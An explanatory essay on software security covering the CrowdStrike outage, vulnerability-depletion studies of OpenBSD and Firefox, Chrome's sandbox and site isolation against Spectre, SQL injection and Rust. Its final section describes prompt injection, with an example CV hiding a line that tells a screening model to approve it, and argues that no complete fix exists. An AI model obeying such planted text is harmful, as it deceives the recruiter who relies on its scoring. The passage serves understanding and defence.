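WannaCry was an argument for installing updates quickly, but updates can also cause failures. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that it affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, though many belonged to organisations that run critical services, including airlines.

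The update was a data file, not a security patch. CrowdStrike's customers install a program, called a sensor, that watches for attacks, and the company regularly sends it data files describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a mismatch in a version of the sensor released in February 2024. One type of data file had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

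The mismatch did no harm at first because the test files and the first four releases accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read a 21st value. One of the July additions required a specific value there. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list of 20, and because it ran in the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole operating system. A checking tool had approved the file because it was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

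CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but each one that had crashed had to be started in a restricted mode so the file could be deleted, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the usual number of sensors were back online.

CrowdStrike tested new versions of the sensor's code in stages, but it did not release these data files in stages. If it had first sent the July file to a small group of computers, those computers would have crashed soon after receiving it, and the company could probably have stopped the release before the file reached most customers. It has since begun releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive.

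Staged release delays protection against new attacks for customers in the later groups. It also reveals only the faults that appear during the early stages. CrowdStrike released new sensor versions in stages, but the mismatch went unnoticed for months because no file had yet used the last field.

### What patching needs

Patching works best when a flaw has a local cause that a programmer can change without disturbing much else. CrowdStrike could correct its mismatch by supplying the missing value and adding a check on the length of the list. Lohn and Hoffman contrasted such cases with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws whose fixes came slowly and reduced computers' performance. They expected similar trouble with machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from data rather than code written by a programmer.

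People also install fixes more slowly when they worry about side effects. An administrator who has seen an update disable a network has good reason to test the next one, but attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. Vendors can shorten this delay by testing updates well and releasing them in stages, though they cannot test every combination of software their customers run.

The fix must then reach every copy that matters. This is easiest when the maker can update machines directly and see which version each one has. The NHS had scanners that only their suppliers could update. NHS Digital could not compel trusts to act on its alerts, and national officials did not know which trusts had acted on them.

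Finally, people must be able to recover from the damage done before the fix arrives, because a patch does not undo it. Hospitals with backups could restore their records, and owners of computers that CrowdStrike had crashed could fix them by deleting one file. A patient whose urgent cancer appointment was cancelled could get another one, but could not recover the lost time.

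## OpenBSD and whether fixing flaws uses them up

Whether years of patching leave a program with noticeably fewer flaws depends on how many it had at the start and how fast its developers add new ones. Spring argued from theory that modern software always contains another flaw, but the theory does not predict whether finding it will take a week or ten years. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of patching by counting reported flaws over time, notably in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first.

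### Sparse or dense

Schneier (2014) raised this question in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, which discusses whether the NSA should report the flaws it finds or keep them for spying. If flaws are sparse, every fix leaves attackers with fewer to use. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so fixing the ones Americans find will hardly slow anyone else down.

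Three months later, Geer (2014) took up the question in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a speech to a security conference. Geer argued that removing one flaw is a clear gain if there are six but makes no detectable difference if there are six thousand. Geer, who ran information security at the investment firm In-Q-Tel, thought flaws were scarce and wanted the US government to corner the market in them by offering ten times any competing bid and publishing whatever it bought. The high prices would attract more people to search for flaws, and publication would make other countries' secret stockpiles worthless. Geer conceded that if flaws were plentiful, the plan would only raise costs for taxpayers and software companies.

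Even if flaws are plentiful, as Schneier thought, two people searching the same program will often find the same one, because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers discovered it independently within two days of each other. If that is typical, fixing a flaw can matter even when thousands remain, because an attacker was likely to find that one soon.

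### Rescorla's doubts about searching

Ten years earlier, Eric Rescorla had looked for evidence that all this searching did any good. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared the break-ins that follow publication of a flaw with the harm of staying silent, which arises only if an attacker finds the same flaw. Publication reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

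where p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, the private cost is the damage while only a few attackers know about it, and the public cost is the damage after everyone does. For example, if the public cost is 100 and the private cost is 20, publication pays only if p is above 83 percent.

Rescorla estimated p, the chance of two people finding the same flaw, from the rate at which people reported flaws. If searchers were using up the supply of flaws, reports about any one version of a program should slow as it aged. If the supply was too large for searchers to reduce noticeably, reports would continue at the same pace and p would be tiny.

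The data came from ICAT, a US government index of known flaws. Rescorla found no clear decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When flaws were grouped by the year they first appeared, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. When Rescorla pooled all the flaws, half of them were found within about 2.5 years, but pooling exaggerates any decline because recent programs cannot yet have old flaws. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show that searching was worth the effort, and suggested moving some of that effort into recovery and faster patching.

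These results do not show that the supply of flaws was constant. Individual programs had so few flaws (FreeBSD had 39) that only a steep decline would have stood out, and the index often left out older versions that contained a flaw. The cost argument also assumes that searchers find flaws in random order. Heartbleed suggests that they do not, and Rescorla accepted that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find.

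### Fifteen versions of OpenBSD

In 2006, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, repeated the test with better data. They chose OpenBSD partly because its developers were known for caring about security. If flaw reports did not decline there, they were unlikely to decline in systems whose developers cared less. OpenBSD also keeps a public record of every change to its code, so they could trace each flaw to the version that introduced it.

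The study covered 7.5 years and fifteen versions of OpenBSD, from version 2.3 in May 1998 to version 3.7 in 2005. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 (62 percent) were already present in version 2.3. But at least 61 percent of the lines in version 3.7 had not changed since version 2.3, so this does not mean the old code was worse than the new.

Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The decline was also slow, with half of the reported old flaws taking at least 2.6 years to find after the release of version 2.3. The true median is probably longer, because the count leaves out flaws that nobody had found by 2005.

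Ozment and Schechter also tried seven statistical models that estimate how many faults remain in a product, but only one fitted acceptably. Under that model, searchers had found about 68 percent of the old flaws, leaving around 40, and the expected wait for the next report had grown from about 20 days to about 42.

So OpenBSD did seem to be running out of old flaws, contrary to what Rescorla had found in most other systems. Ozment and Schechter note that he did find a decline in an older version of Red Hat Linux, 6.2, though other factors might explain it. The researchers may have exaggerated the trend in OpenBSD, because when an outside supplier fixed several secret flaws in one release, they often had to count them as one.

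### How hard people were looking

A more serious limit is that nobody recorded how many people were searching OpenBSD for flaws, how skilled they were or how long they spent. Reports may have halved because fewer flaws were left or because fewer people were looking.

A method from ecology shows how much this matters. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, described how biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond by catching some, removing them and hunting again for the same length of time. If each hunt catches the same share of the frogs present, a first catch of 78 and a second of 57 imply that the pond held about 290. Geer suggested reading the OpenBSD study in this way. With catches of 58 and 28, the formula gives

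58² ÷ (58 − 28) ≈ 112

old flaws at the start, most of which people had found by 2005.

That estimate assumes equal effort in both halves. Suppose instead that searchers worked half as hard in the second half and so found only half as many flaws as they would have with full effort. Full effort would then have found 56 flaws instead of 28, and the estimate becomes 58² ÷ (58 − 56), or about 1,700. In that case, searchers had found only a small fraction of the flaws. If effort had risen, the total would have been smaller than 112. Rescorla had the same difficulty, because his only measure of effort was the number of flaws people found. Reports can also jump when the way people search changes, as they did in 2026 when people began searching with AI tools.

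There is evidence that the number of flaws found depends a good deal on the people searching. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues examined 700 releases of 38 popular software packages. In 62 percent of the releases, the wait for the first exploitable flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second, even though new software should have the most easy flaws. The typical wait for the first flaw was 110 days, and it was shorter when a release reused old code, which attackers already knew. They concluded that early discoveries depend mainly on how familiar searchers are with a program rather than on how well it was written. A period without reported flaws after release is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe.

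### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added data on the Firefox web browser from 2011 to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. Half of the OpenBSD flaws lasted more than 477 days from the release that introduced them to the patch, and a tenth lasted more than 7.3 years. Half of the Firefox flaws lasted more than 308 days.

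Shi and colleagues' figure for OpenBSD is about half of Ozment and Schechter's 2.6 years, but the two studies measured different things. Ozment and Schechter's figure covers only flaws already present in 1998, and when unsure of a flaw's age, they chose the earliest possible date. Shi and colleagues included flaws in newer code. For their main figures, they dated each flaw from the most recent change to the lines that the patch later altered, so many flaws may be older than they appear. The earliest and latest possible dates agreed for only 38 percent of the OpenBSD flaws.

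Shi and colleagues found that the number of known flaws per line of code fell in almost every new OpenBSD release, with a similar trend in Firefox, and concluded that both programs had become more secure. But this measure makes recent releases look better than older ones, because it counts only flaws found by the end of the study, and people had less time to find flaws in recent releases. Suppose people found ten flaws a year in a program's original code, no matter how many had already been fixed. By the end of the study, a release from twenty years earlier would have 200 known flaws, and one from a year earlier would have ten. The researchers acknowledged that the latest releases probably had more flaws than their figures showed.

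Using the dates of the reports avoids this problem. Of the 263 OpenBSD flaws, 114 were reported after the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. The rate fell from about 20 a year before late 2005 to about 8 a year afterwards, so the decline seems to have continued. It is still impossible to tell how much of the decline came from a change in effort.

The number of known flaws per line of new code rose and fell from release to release in both programs, and Shi and colleagues concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. The bias towards recent releases strengthens this finding, because it should have made the newest code look safer than it was. Ozment and Schechter had seen similar swings. People reported 33 flaws per million lines of code new in OpenBSD 2.4, compared with fewer than nine per million in the original code and none in the code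 added in version 2.8. Version 2.4 had introduced new encryption software, which may have drawn extra attention from people looking for flaws.

At a typical point in the study, Firefox also had more than ten times as many undiscovered flaws per line as OpenBSD, judging by what people found later. OpenBSD's developers had checked their whole code base by hand, which probably explains part of the gap. But Firefox has far more users, its makers pay for reports of flaws, and attackers have more reason to study it, so part of the gap may come from people searching Firefox more.

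### Old flaws run out while new ones arrive

Both OpenBSD studies suggest that people gradually remove old flaws while developers add new ones. The following example shows how these processes combine, using illustrative figures rather than measurements of OpenBSD. Suppose a program starts with 80 flaws, and people find and fix them at a constant rate, so that each flaw has an even chance of being gone after 2.6 years. Its developers also add ten new flaws a year, which people fix as quickly as the old ones.

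| Years | Old flaws left | Newer flaws present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 2.6 | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| 5.2 | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| 7.8 | 10 | 33 | 43 |

After 7.8 years, which is three half-lives, only one eighth of the old flaws remain, but the program still has more than half as many flaws as it started with because developers keep adding new ones. The total stops falling when people remove flaws as fast as developers add them. A half-life of 2.6 years corresponds to a removal rate of about 0.267 per flaw per year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 2.6). With ten flaws added each year, the total therefore settles at about 37 (10 divided by 0.267) instead of falling to zero.

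Finding flaws twice as fast or adding half as many would halve that figure. If the developers stopped changing the program, the total would eventually approach zero, but most software in use has to change.

Ozment and Schechter found that a constant rate of removal did not fit their data, and their figure of 2.6 years is the median age of reported flaws, not a true half-life. If searchers find the easy flaws first, the remaining ones take longer and longer to find, and some old flaws could stay in a program for decades.

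### A few careful programs in a great deal of code

OpenBSD is unusually well maintained, so the supply of flaws may be quite different in other software. In 2016, Robert Graham argued on the Errata Security blog for a position between sparse and dense. He wrote that flaws are sparse in heavily studied programs such as the Chrome browser, and that each fix there helps. But he also argued that there is so much software, changing so quickly, that programmers add flaws faster than researchers can remove them, and that fixing one in an obscure internet-connected gadget makes almost no difference to the total.

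In *Curves of Error*, Geer (2019) made a rough estimate of 4 billion new flaws a year by multiplying 100 billion lines of code by 40 flaws per thousand lines. That figure covers programming errors of every kind, only some of which are vulnerabilities, and it could be far off. But even a thousandth of it, 4 million a year, would be far more than researchers could hope to find one by one.

Graham cited prices as evidence for the first half. He said that a hacker could earn $1 million for an iPhone flaw in 2016, while fifteen years earlier Windows flaws were so easy to find that the NSA had no need to buy them. Prices may help with the problem of unmeasured effort, because a flaw that takes months of skilled work to find should cost more than one that takes an afternoon. Ozment and Schechter thought the cost of finding a flaw might measure security better than the rate of reports. But prices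 also rise when more governments want to buy, so a high price does not prove that few flaws are left.

If Graham is right, searching for flaws helps most in programs that many people depend on and many experts examine. Users of other software have less reason to expect that fixes will reduce the number of flaws, but its developers can still limit what an attacker gains from each one. OpenBSD's developers also added safeguards, such as placing data at random locations in memory, that made some flaws less severe without reducing their number.

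## The Chrome browser, sandboxing and defence in depth

Limiting the damage from flaws is hard in web browsers because they constantly run code from strangers. Most web pages contain programs, usually written in JavaScript, that start as soon as the page loads. The browser also has to interpret images and documents that could come from anyone.

In 2008 Google released Chrome, which it built on the open-source browser Chromium. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) called perfect code "almost impossible" in a project of that size and complexity. The developers therefore assumed that attackers would find flaws, and ran the riskiest parts of the browser in a sandbox, which limits what a program can read, change or contact.

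Attacking a browser was also cheap. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008) put the cost of a web address and a valid security certificate at about $5. In an earlier study, they had attracted a quarter of a million visitors to a site for about $50. Most browsers then ran as a single unit with all the user's permissions, so a flaw in the code that decoded images could let a malicious page read the user's files or install software.

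### Giving each program only what it needs

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the idea behind Chrome's design in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Since designers could not anticipate every threat, they offered eight principles for making flaws fewer and less serious.

The best-known principle is least privilege, which gives every program and user only the permissions they need. An accident or a break-in can then do less damage, and investigators have fewer programs to examine afterwards. Developers now apply the same rule to AI agents.

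Under several of the other principles, a system should refuse access unless a rule allows it, because a mistake in such a rule usually blocks somebody who will complain, whereas a gap in a list of prohibitions can go unnoticed. The system should check every access and, where possible, require two separate keys, as a bank does for a safe-deposit box. The protective machinery should be simple enough to inspect line by line, secure even if attackers know how it works, and easy to use, since people will otherwise make mistakes with it.

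The last principle, least common mechanism, is to minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on. Any shared part can carry information from one user to another, and a fault in it can harm everybody.

### How a confined program can still leak

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) had already shown why limiting a program's permissions may not be enough. Suppose a customer gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns. The customer can stop the program from opening other files or sending messages, but it may still be able to pass the data to the program's owner.

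The program can leak the customer's data through the bill. If it can choose among 1,024 different charges, each bill can carry ten bits of data. The program can also leak data by computing heavily for a moment to signal a one and pausing to signal a zero, while a second program on the same machine detects its own work slowing down and speeding up. Lampson called this second method a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

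Total isolation would stop the leaks, but a program that cannot call other programs is of little use. Lampson thought a system's designers could block the channels one by one, but doubted any rigorous method would find them all. An easier option was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing covert channels seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty".

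### How Chrome divided the browser

A web page also needs some contact with the outside world to load data and respond to clicks. Chrome's designers therefore divided the browser into processes, running programs with separate areas of memory. One privileged browser process handles files, the network and the screen. Other processes, called renderers, interpret web pages and run their JavaScript. In 2008 Chrome used roughly one renderer for each tab.

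Each renderer runs in a sandbox. On Windows, a process has a token that the operating system checks when the process tries to open a file or another protected object. Chrome gives the renderer a token that fails almost every check. Chrome also stops the renderer from starting other programs or using the clipboard.

For nearly everything else, the renderer has to send the browser process one of a narrow set of requests:

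- To show a page, the renderer draws a picture of it in memory, and the browser process copies the picture into the window.
- Keystrokes and clicks go to the browser process first, which forwards only those meant for the page. A hijacked renderer therefore cannot record a password typed into another program.
- When a user uploads a file, the browser process displays the list of files and records which one the user picks. The renderer can upload only that file.
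- The browser process fetches web addresses for the renderer but normally refuses addresses that point to files on the user's own disk.

The division also determines where risky work happens. The browser process downloads the small icon shown beside a site's address, but a renderer decodes it and returns a plain grid of pixels. A malicious icon can therefore take over only the renderer.

An attacker who wants the user's files must therefore exploit two flaws. The first is in the renderer, which the attacker reaches by luring the user to a malicious page. The attacker's code then has only the renderer's few permissions. To escape the sandbox, the attacker must exploit a second flaw, either in how the browser process handles requests or in the operating system that enforces the sandbox.

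The 2008 design left some gaps. Plug-ins such as Flash, which played video and games, ran outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions because many sites depended on them. Websites also had little protection from each other. An attacker who controlled a renderer could obtain saved passwords and every site's cookies, the small files that keep users logged in. The designers accepted this because stricter separation would have broken many existing pages.

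### How many flaws the design would have contained

Barth and colleagues tested the design against all 129 vulnerabilities patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008. They worked out which part of Chromium each one would have been in. The 54 most serious let an attacker run any code.

| Where the flaw would have been | Flaws that let an attacker run any code |
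|---|---|
| Renderer | 38 |
| Browser process | 11 |
| Could not be classified | 5 |

The sandbox would have limited the damage from the 38 renderer flaws, about 70 percent of the total. More sandboxing would have done little about the rest. Eight of the 11 flaws in the browser process came from passing unchecked data to the operating system, and some part of the browser has to communicate with the operating system.

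The designers made this estimate while employed by Google, and it has other limits. Each browser maker counted flaws differently, and one Firefox entry could cover 20 or 30 separate bugs. The estimate assumes the sandbox works. It also describes only past flaws, and attackers who can no longer profit from renderer flaws have a reason to look for flaws elsewhere.

The sandbox had a small test before Chromium's first public release, when the team learned that a malicious page could make the renderer request any address and then read the response. When the team tried this with a file on the user's disk, the browser process refused the request. But it did fetch pages from other websites, so the sandbox protected the user's files but not their data on those sites.

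### How Spectre got past the checks

In January 2018 researchers published Spectre, a group of attacks that use a processor's guesses to read data that a program should not be able to read. Fetching a value from main memory can take a processor hundreds of steps. If the next instruction depends on that value, the processor guesses the result and continues, then discards the work if the guess was wrong. Designers had assumed that this discarded work did not affect security.

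Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed that they did. Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies within a list before reading it. An attack on this check works as follows:

1. The attacker makes many valid requests, which train the processor to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker then asks for a position far beyond the end of the list, after making sure that the list's length is slow to fetch.
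3. While waiting for the length, the processor guesses that the request is valid and reads a secret byte from beyond the list.
4. The processor uses the byte, which has 256 possible values, to choose which of 256 places in a second list to read.
5. The length arrives and the processor discards its work, but the place it read stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data.
6. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places. The fast one reveals the secret byte.

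Repeating these steps reveals more of the memory, one byte at a time. The cache works as a covert channel, much like the changes in speed that Lampson described 45 years earlier.

Kocher and colleagues carried out Spectre attacks on Intel, AMD and ARM-based processors. One version crossed the boundary between processes. The processes had separate memory but shared the hardware that made the processor's predictions, so an attacker's program could train that hardware to predict wrongly while the processor ran a different program.

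The researchers also wrote a JavaScript program that read data from the browser process it ran in. This was a serious problem for Chrome, which often put several sites in one process. An advertisement from another site, for example, normally shared a process with the page around it, and only software checks kept their data apart. Spectre bypassed these checks without needing a bug in the browser.

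Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine, had tried to fix Spectre in software. In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), they described it as a fundamental design flaw that experts had overlooked for decades. They concluded that no known software fix was comprehensive, and that untrusted code could read all the memory in its own process.

Browser makers had first given web pages less precise clocks to make timing harder. Attackers could get round this by amplifying small time differences or building their own clocks, and the change disrupted legitimate applications such as the design program AutoCAD. Researchers were still working on the timing problem eight years later, when *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) described how remote timers could be used to leak data from cloud computers. Changes to the way browsers translate JavaScript slowed some tasks by up to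 15 percent and did not cover every version of the attack.

### One site per process

Chrome's long-term defence against Spectre was site isolation, which limits each renderer to pages from one website. If a news page contains an advertisement from another site, the two run in separate processes, and Chrome combines their images on the screen. An attacker using Spectre inside the advertisement's process can therefore steal little of value.

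Separating the pages was not enough, because web pages can load images and scripts from other sites. A malicious page could request a user's bank data as if it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the data would already be in the attacker's process. Chrome therefore checks the type of each response and withholds many that are likely to contain private data. It lets doubtful cases through so that existing pages keep working.

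The Chrome team began work on Site Isolation before anyone knew about Spectre, to defend against attackers who took over a renderer. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that the work took five years and that about 350 contributors added or changed 450,000 lines of code. By July 2018 Google had switched Site Isolation on for 99 percent of desktop users (*Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome*, 2018).

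The main drawback was higher memory use. Reis and colleagues compared Windows users with and without site isolation and found that the typical number of renderers rose from 4.4 to 6.2 with it. Each renderer was smaller, however, so Chrome's total memory use rose by only 9 to 13 percent. Pages took at most 2.25 percent longer to begin appearing, although going back to an earlier page could take 28 percent longer. Google accepted these drawbacks and was able to restore precise clocks and remove the changes that had slowed JavaScript.

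Site isolation took longer to arrive on Android and in Firefox. On Android, Chrome 77 introduced it only for sites that users log into, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. Mozilla started a similar project for Firefox in April 2018 and began rolling it out in 2021, The Hacker News (2021) reported.

Reports of flaws that let one site read another's data fell from nine in the six months before Chrome's change to two in the six months after. These numbers are small and, as with OpenBSD, nobody measured how hard people were looking for flaws. The stronger argument for site isolation is that it moves other sites' data out of the attacker's process, so it protects even against undiscovered versions of Spectre that read only from that process. Attacks that cross between processes still need fixes in the operating system or the processor.

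### What the layers have in common

Recent attacks on Chrome's sandbox have often exploited flaws in the software and hardware underneath it. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 flaws that attackers used in 2025 before a fix was public. Fewer than 10 percent were in browsers, while 44 percent were in operating systems. The researchers took this as a sign that browser defences were working, but noted that attackers had also become better at hiding.

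The same review found that the year's sandbox escapes all targeted particular operating systems or hardware rather than the sandbox's general design. On some Android phones, attackers had to combine three flaws, in Chrome's renderer, the graphics chip's software and a driver, because Chrome and Android had several barriers. On some Samsung phones, attackers needed only one flaw to reach every photo and video, because a Samsung service decoded images without a separate sandbox.

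The general design has had holes too. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reported that an AI tool had found a flaw through which a hijacked renderer could trick the browser process into reading the user's files. Preventing this was one aim of the 2008 design, and the flaw had been in the code for more than 13 years.

### The arithmetic of layers

Engineers use the name defence in depth for several layers of protection arranged so that one failure does not cause the harm. A simple calculation shows how much the layers depend on being independent. Suppose there are three, and an attack has a 10 percent chance of getting through each. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all three is

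0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is also a 2 percent chance of a shared fault that defeats all three at once, such as a flaw in the processor they run on. The attack succeeds if that fault exists, and otherwise it still has its 0.1 percent chance:

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) = 0.02098

About 2.1 percent of attacks now get through, roughly 21 times as many as before. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such probabilities for Chrome. The next table extends the example to other numbers of layers.

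| Layers | Attacks that get through if layers are independent | With a 2 percent shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

The second layer is well worth having in either case. With the shared fault, however, a fourth layer makes almost no difference, and no number of layers can bring the figure below 2 percent. Halving the chance of the shared fault would cut the figure for three layers to about 1.1 percent. Two layers with no shared fault would let through 1 percent, less than 20 layers with a shared fault would.

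Layers can also fail together because the same attacker is good at breaking all of them. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert with an 82 percent chance of getting through any layer, while the others have a 2 percent chance. Each layer on its own stops 90 percent of attackers. But about 5.5 percent get through all three layers, nearly all of them experts, compared with the 0.1 percent we would get by multiplying the three 10 percent failure rates.

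Once a system has two or three layers, their independence therefore matters more than their number. Independence is also harder to check, because people can count layers but may not know what they share. For example, a browser's software checks and the operating system's separation of processes both relied on the processor to leave no trace of instructions it had executed speculatively and then discarded, though before 2018 they looked like two different protections.

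## SQL injection, prompt injection and removing a whole class of flaw

Chrome's layers limit what an attacker can do with a flaw, but they leave the flaw in place. A single design change can sometimes remove a whole class of flaw, meaning all the vulnerabilities that share one underlying cause, including those nobody has found. The best-known example is SQL injection, in which text typed into a web page alters the commands that a site sends to its database. Prompt injection, a flaw in systems built on AI models, looks like the same mistake, but nobody has found an equally complete fix for it.

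### How a form field can rewrite a query

Most databases take instructions in a language called SQL. Suppose a chain of bookshops has a web page where visitors type the name of a town to find its branches. When someone types Leeds, the site sends the database this query:

```
SELECT address FROM shops WHERE town = 'Leeds'
```

The quotation marks show the database where the town's name starts and stops. If the site simply pastes in whatever the visitor types, a visitor can supply quotation marks as well. Typing `Leeds' OR town = 'York` turns the query into:

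```
SELECT address FROM shops WHERE town = 'Leeds' OR town = 'York'
```

The database now lists the branches in two towns. This does no harm, because the addresses are public, but the programmer meant visitors only to supply a town name, and this one has changed the query itself. On a site that holds private records, the same mistake could let an outsider read or change them. It also affects honest visitors. Anyone looking for the branch in L'Aquila, Italy, gets an error, because the apostrophe ends the name after one letter.

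A programmer could try to filter out dangerous input. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), called such filters brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass. They recommended parameterised queries, in which the programmer writes the query with a gap:

```
SELECT address FROM shops WHERE town = ?
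```

The database receives this text first and fixes its structure as a comparison between one column and one value. The visitor's text arrives separately and can only be that value. Given the odd entry above, the database looks for a town whose full name is "Leeds' OR town = 'York" and finds none, while L'Aquila works normally. The programmer does not need a list of dangerous inputs, because no input can change the structure once the database has fixed it.

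### A fix that was slow to spread

Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s. MySQL, a widely used database, introduced the feature behind parameterised queries in 2004, and by 2007 critics were calling the flaw "unforgivable". But attacks peaked only around 2010, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an analysis by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published it in December 2025. By 2010 many websites depended on SQL databases, and few had protected them. After a decade of break-ins, developers adopted better defaults, and David C now considers the flaw rare on websites.

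Other evidence looks less encouraging. In 2023 attackers used SQL injection to steal data through a file-transfer product made by the company Progress. The attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to figures from the security firm Emsisoft cited in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third a year earlier.

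These accounts can all be true. MITRE ranks causes of flaws against one another across all kinds of software, so a high ranking does not mean that a typical website has the flaw, or that the number of cases has risen. Only four of the SQL injection flaws behind the 2025 ranking were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The 2023 attacks show how much damage one remaining flaw can do when thousands of organisations use the same product.

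Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection only where programmers use them, and one careless exception is enough to let an attacker in. CISA and the FBI therefore asked software companies to give their programmers tools that use parameterised queries by default, and to check every proposed code change for exceptions.

### Android and memory-safe languages

The flaw in the finger program that the Morris worm used in 1988 belongs to another large class, unsafe use of memory. The programming languages C and C++ largely rely on programmers to keep a program within its own areas of memory, and programmers make mistakes. Memory-safe languages such as Rust handle most of this automatically. Rust's compiler, which translates the programmer's text into machine code, rejects many kinds of unsafe memory use, and a Rust program normally stops if it tries to read or write past the end of a list.

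Google reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, as its developers wrote more new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had fallen below 20 percent in 2025. Google's developers concentrated on new code, which was also where OpenBSD kept gaining flaws, rather than rewriting the whole system.

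A falling share could also mean that other kinds of flaw had become more common, so the number of flaws per line is better evidence. Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for its C and C++ code was about 1,000 per million. One flaw is too few for a precise rate, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But at the old rate, 5 million lines would contain about 5,000 such flaws, and a shorter search is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

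Rust has not eliminated memory-safety flaws entirely. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is marked "unsafe", which lets programmers do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware. The one flaw was in unsafe code in an image-decoding library, and Google fixed it before public release. Android's memory manager would have made it impossible to exploit anyway. It puts guard areas around some blocks of memory, so an attempt to overrun this one would have crashed the program instead of silently corrupting its data.

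Changes written in Rust also spent about 25 percent less time in review than those in C++, and developers were about a quarter as likely to have to undo a medium or large change. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, though it did not assign the languages at random.

### Why a language model lacks this boundary

Software built on a language model often puts the developer's instructions and outside text into the same prompt. In David C's example of a system for recruiters, the developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, and the system then adds an applicant's CV to the prompt. The applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model follows that line, it treats the applicant's text as an instruction from the recruiter. This is prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022.

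The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text, with no separate slot for the CV, and predicts the next token. Developers can mark outside text as data, use another program to look for suspicious passages, or train the model to give priority to their instructions. David C accepts that such measures can make attacks harder, but argues that they add a distinction the underlying technology does not make. Blocking known phrases works poorly because people can reword an instruction in endless ways.

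SQL also mixes commands and data, and ITPro's *FBI and CISA say it’s time to delete SQL injection flaws* quotes a description of it as making "no real distinction" between the two. But a database follows a fixed grammar, so it can work out a query's structure before it receives the visitor's text. A language model has no such step and processes the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's CV in the same calculation.

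David C therefore prefers to compare prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special permissions for the outsider's benefit. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Developers should assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow, and should not use a language model where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

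Others were still making similar arguments in 2026. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, had called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures, without proof, that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

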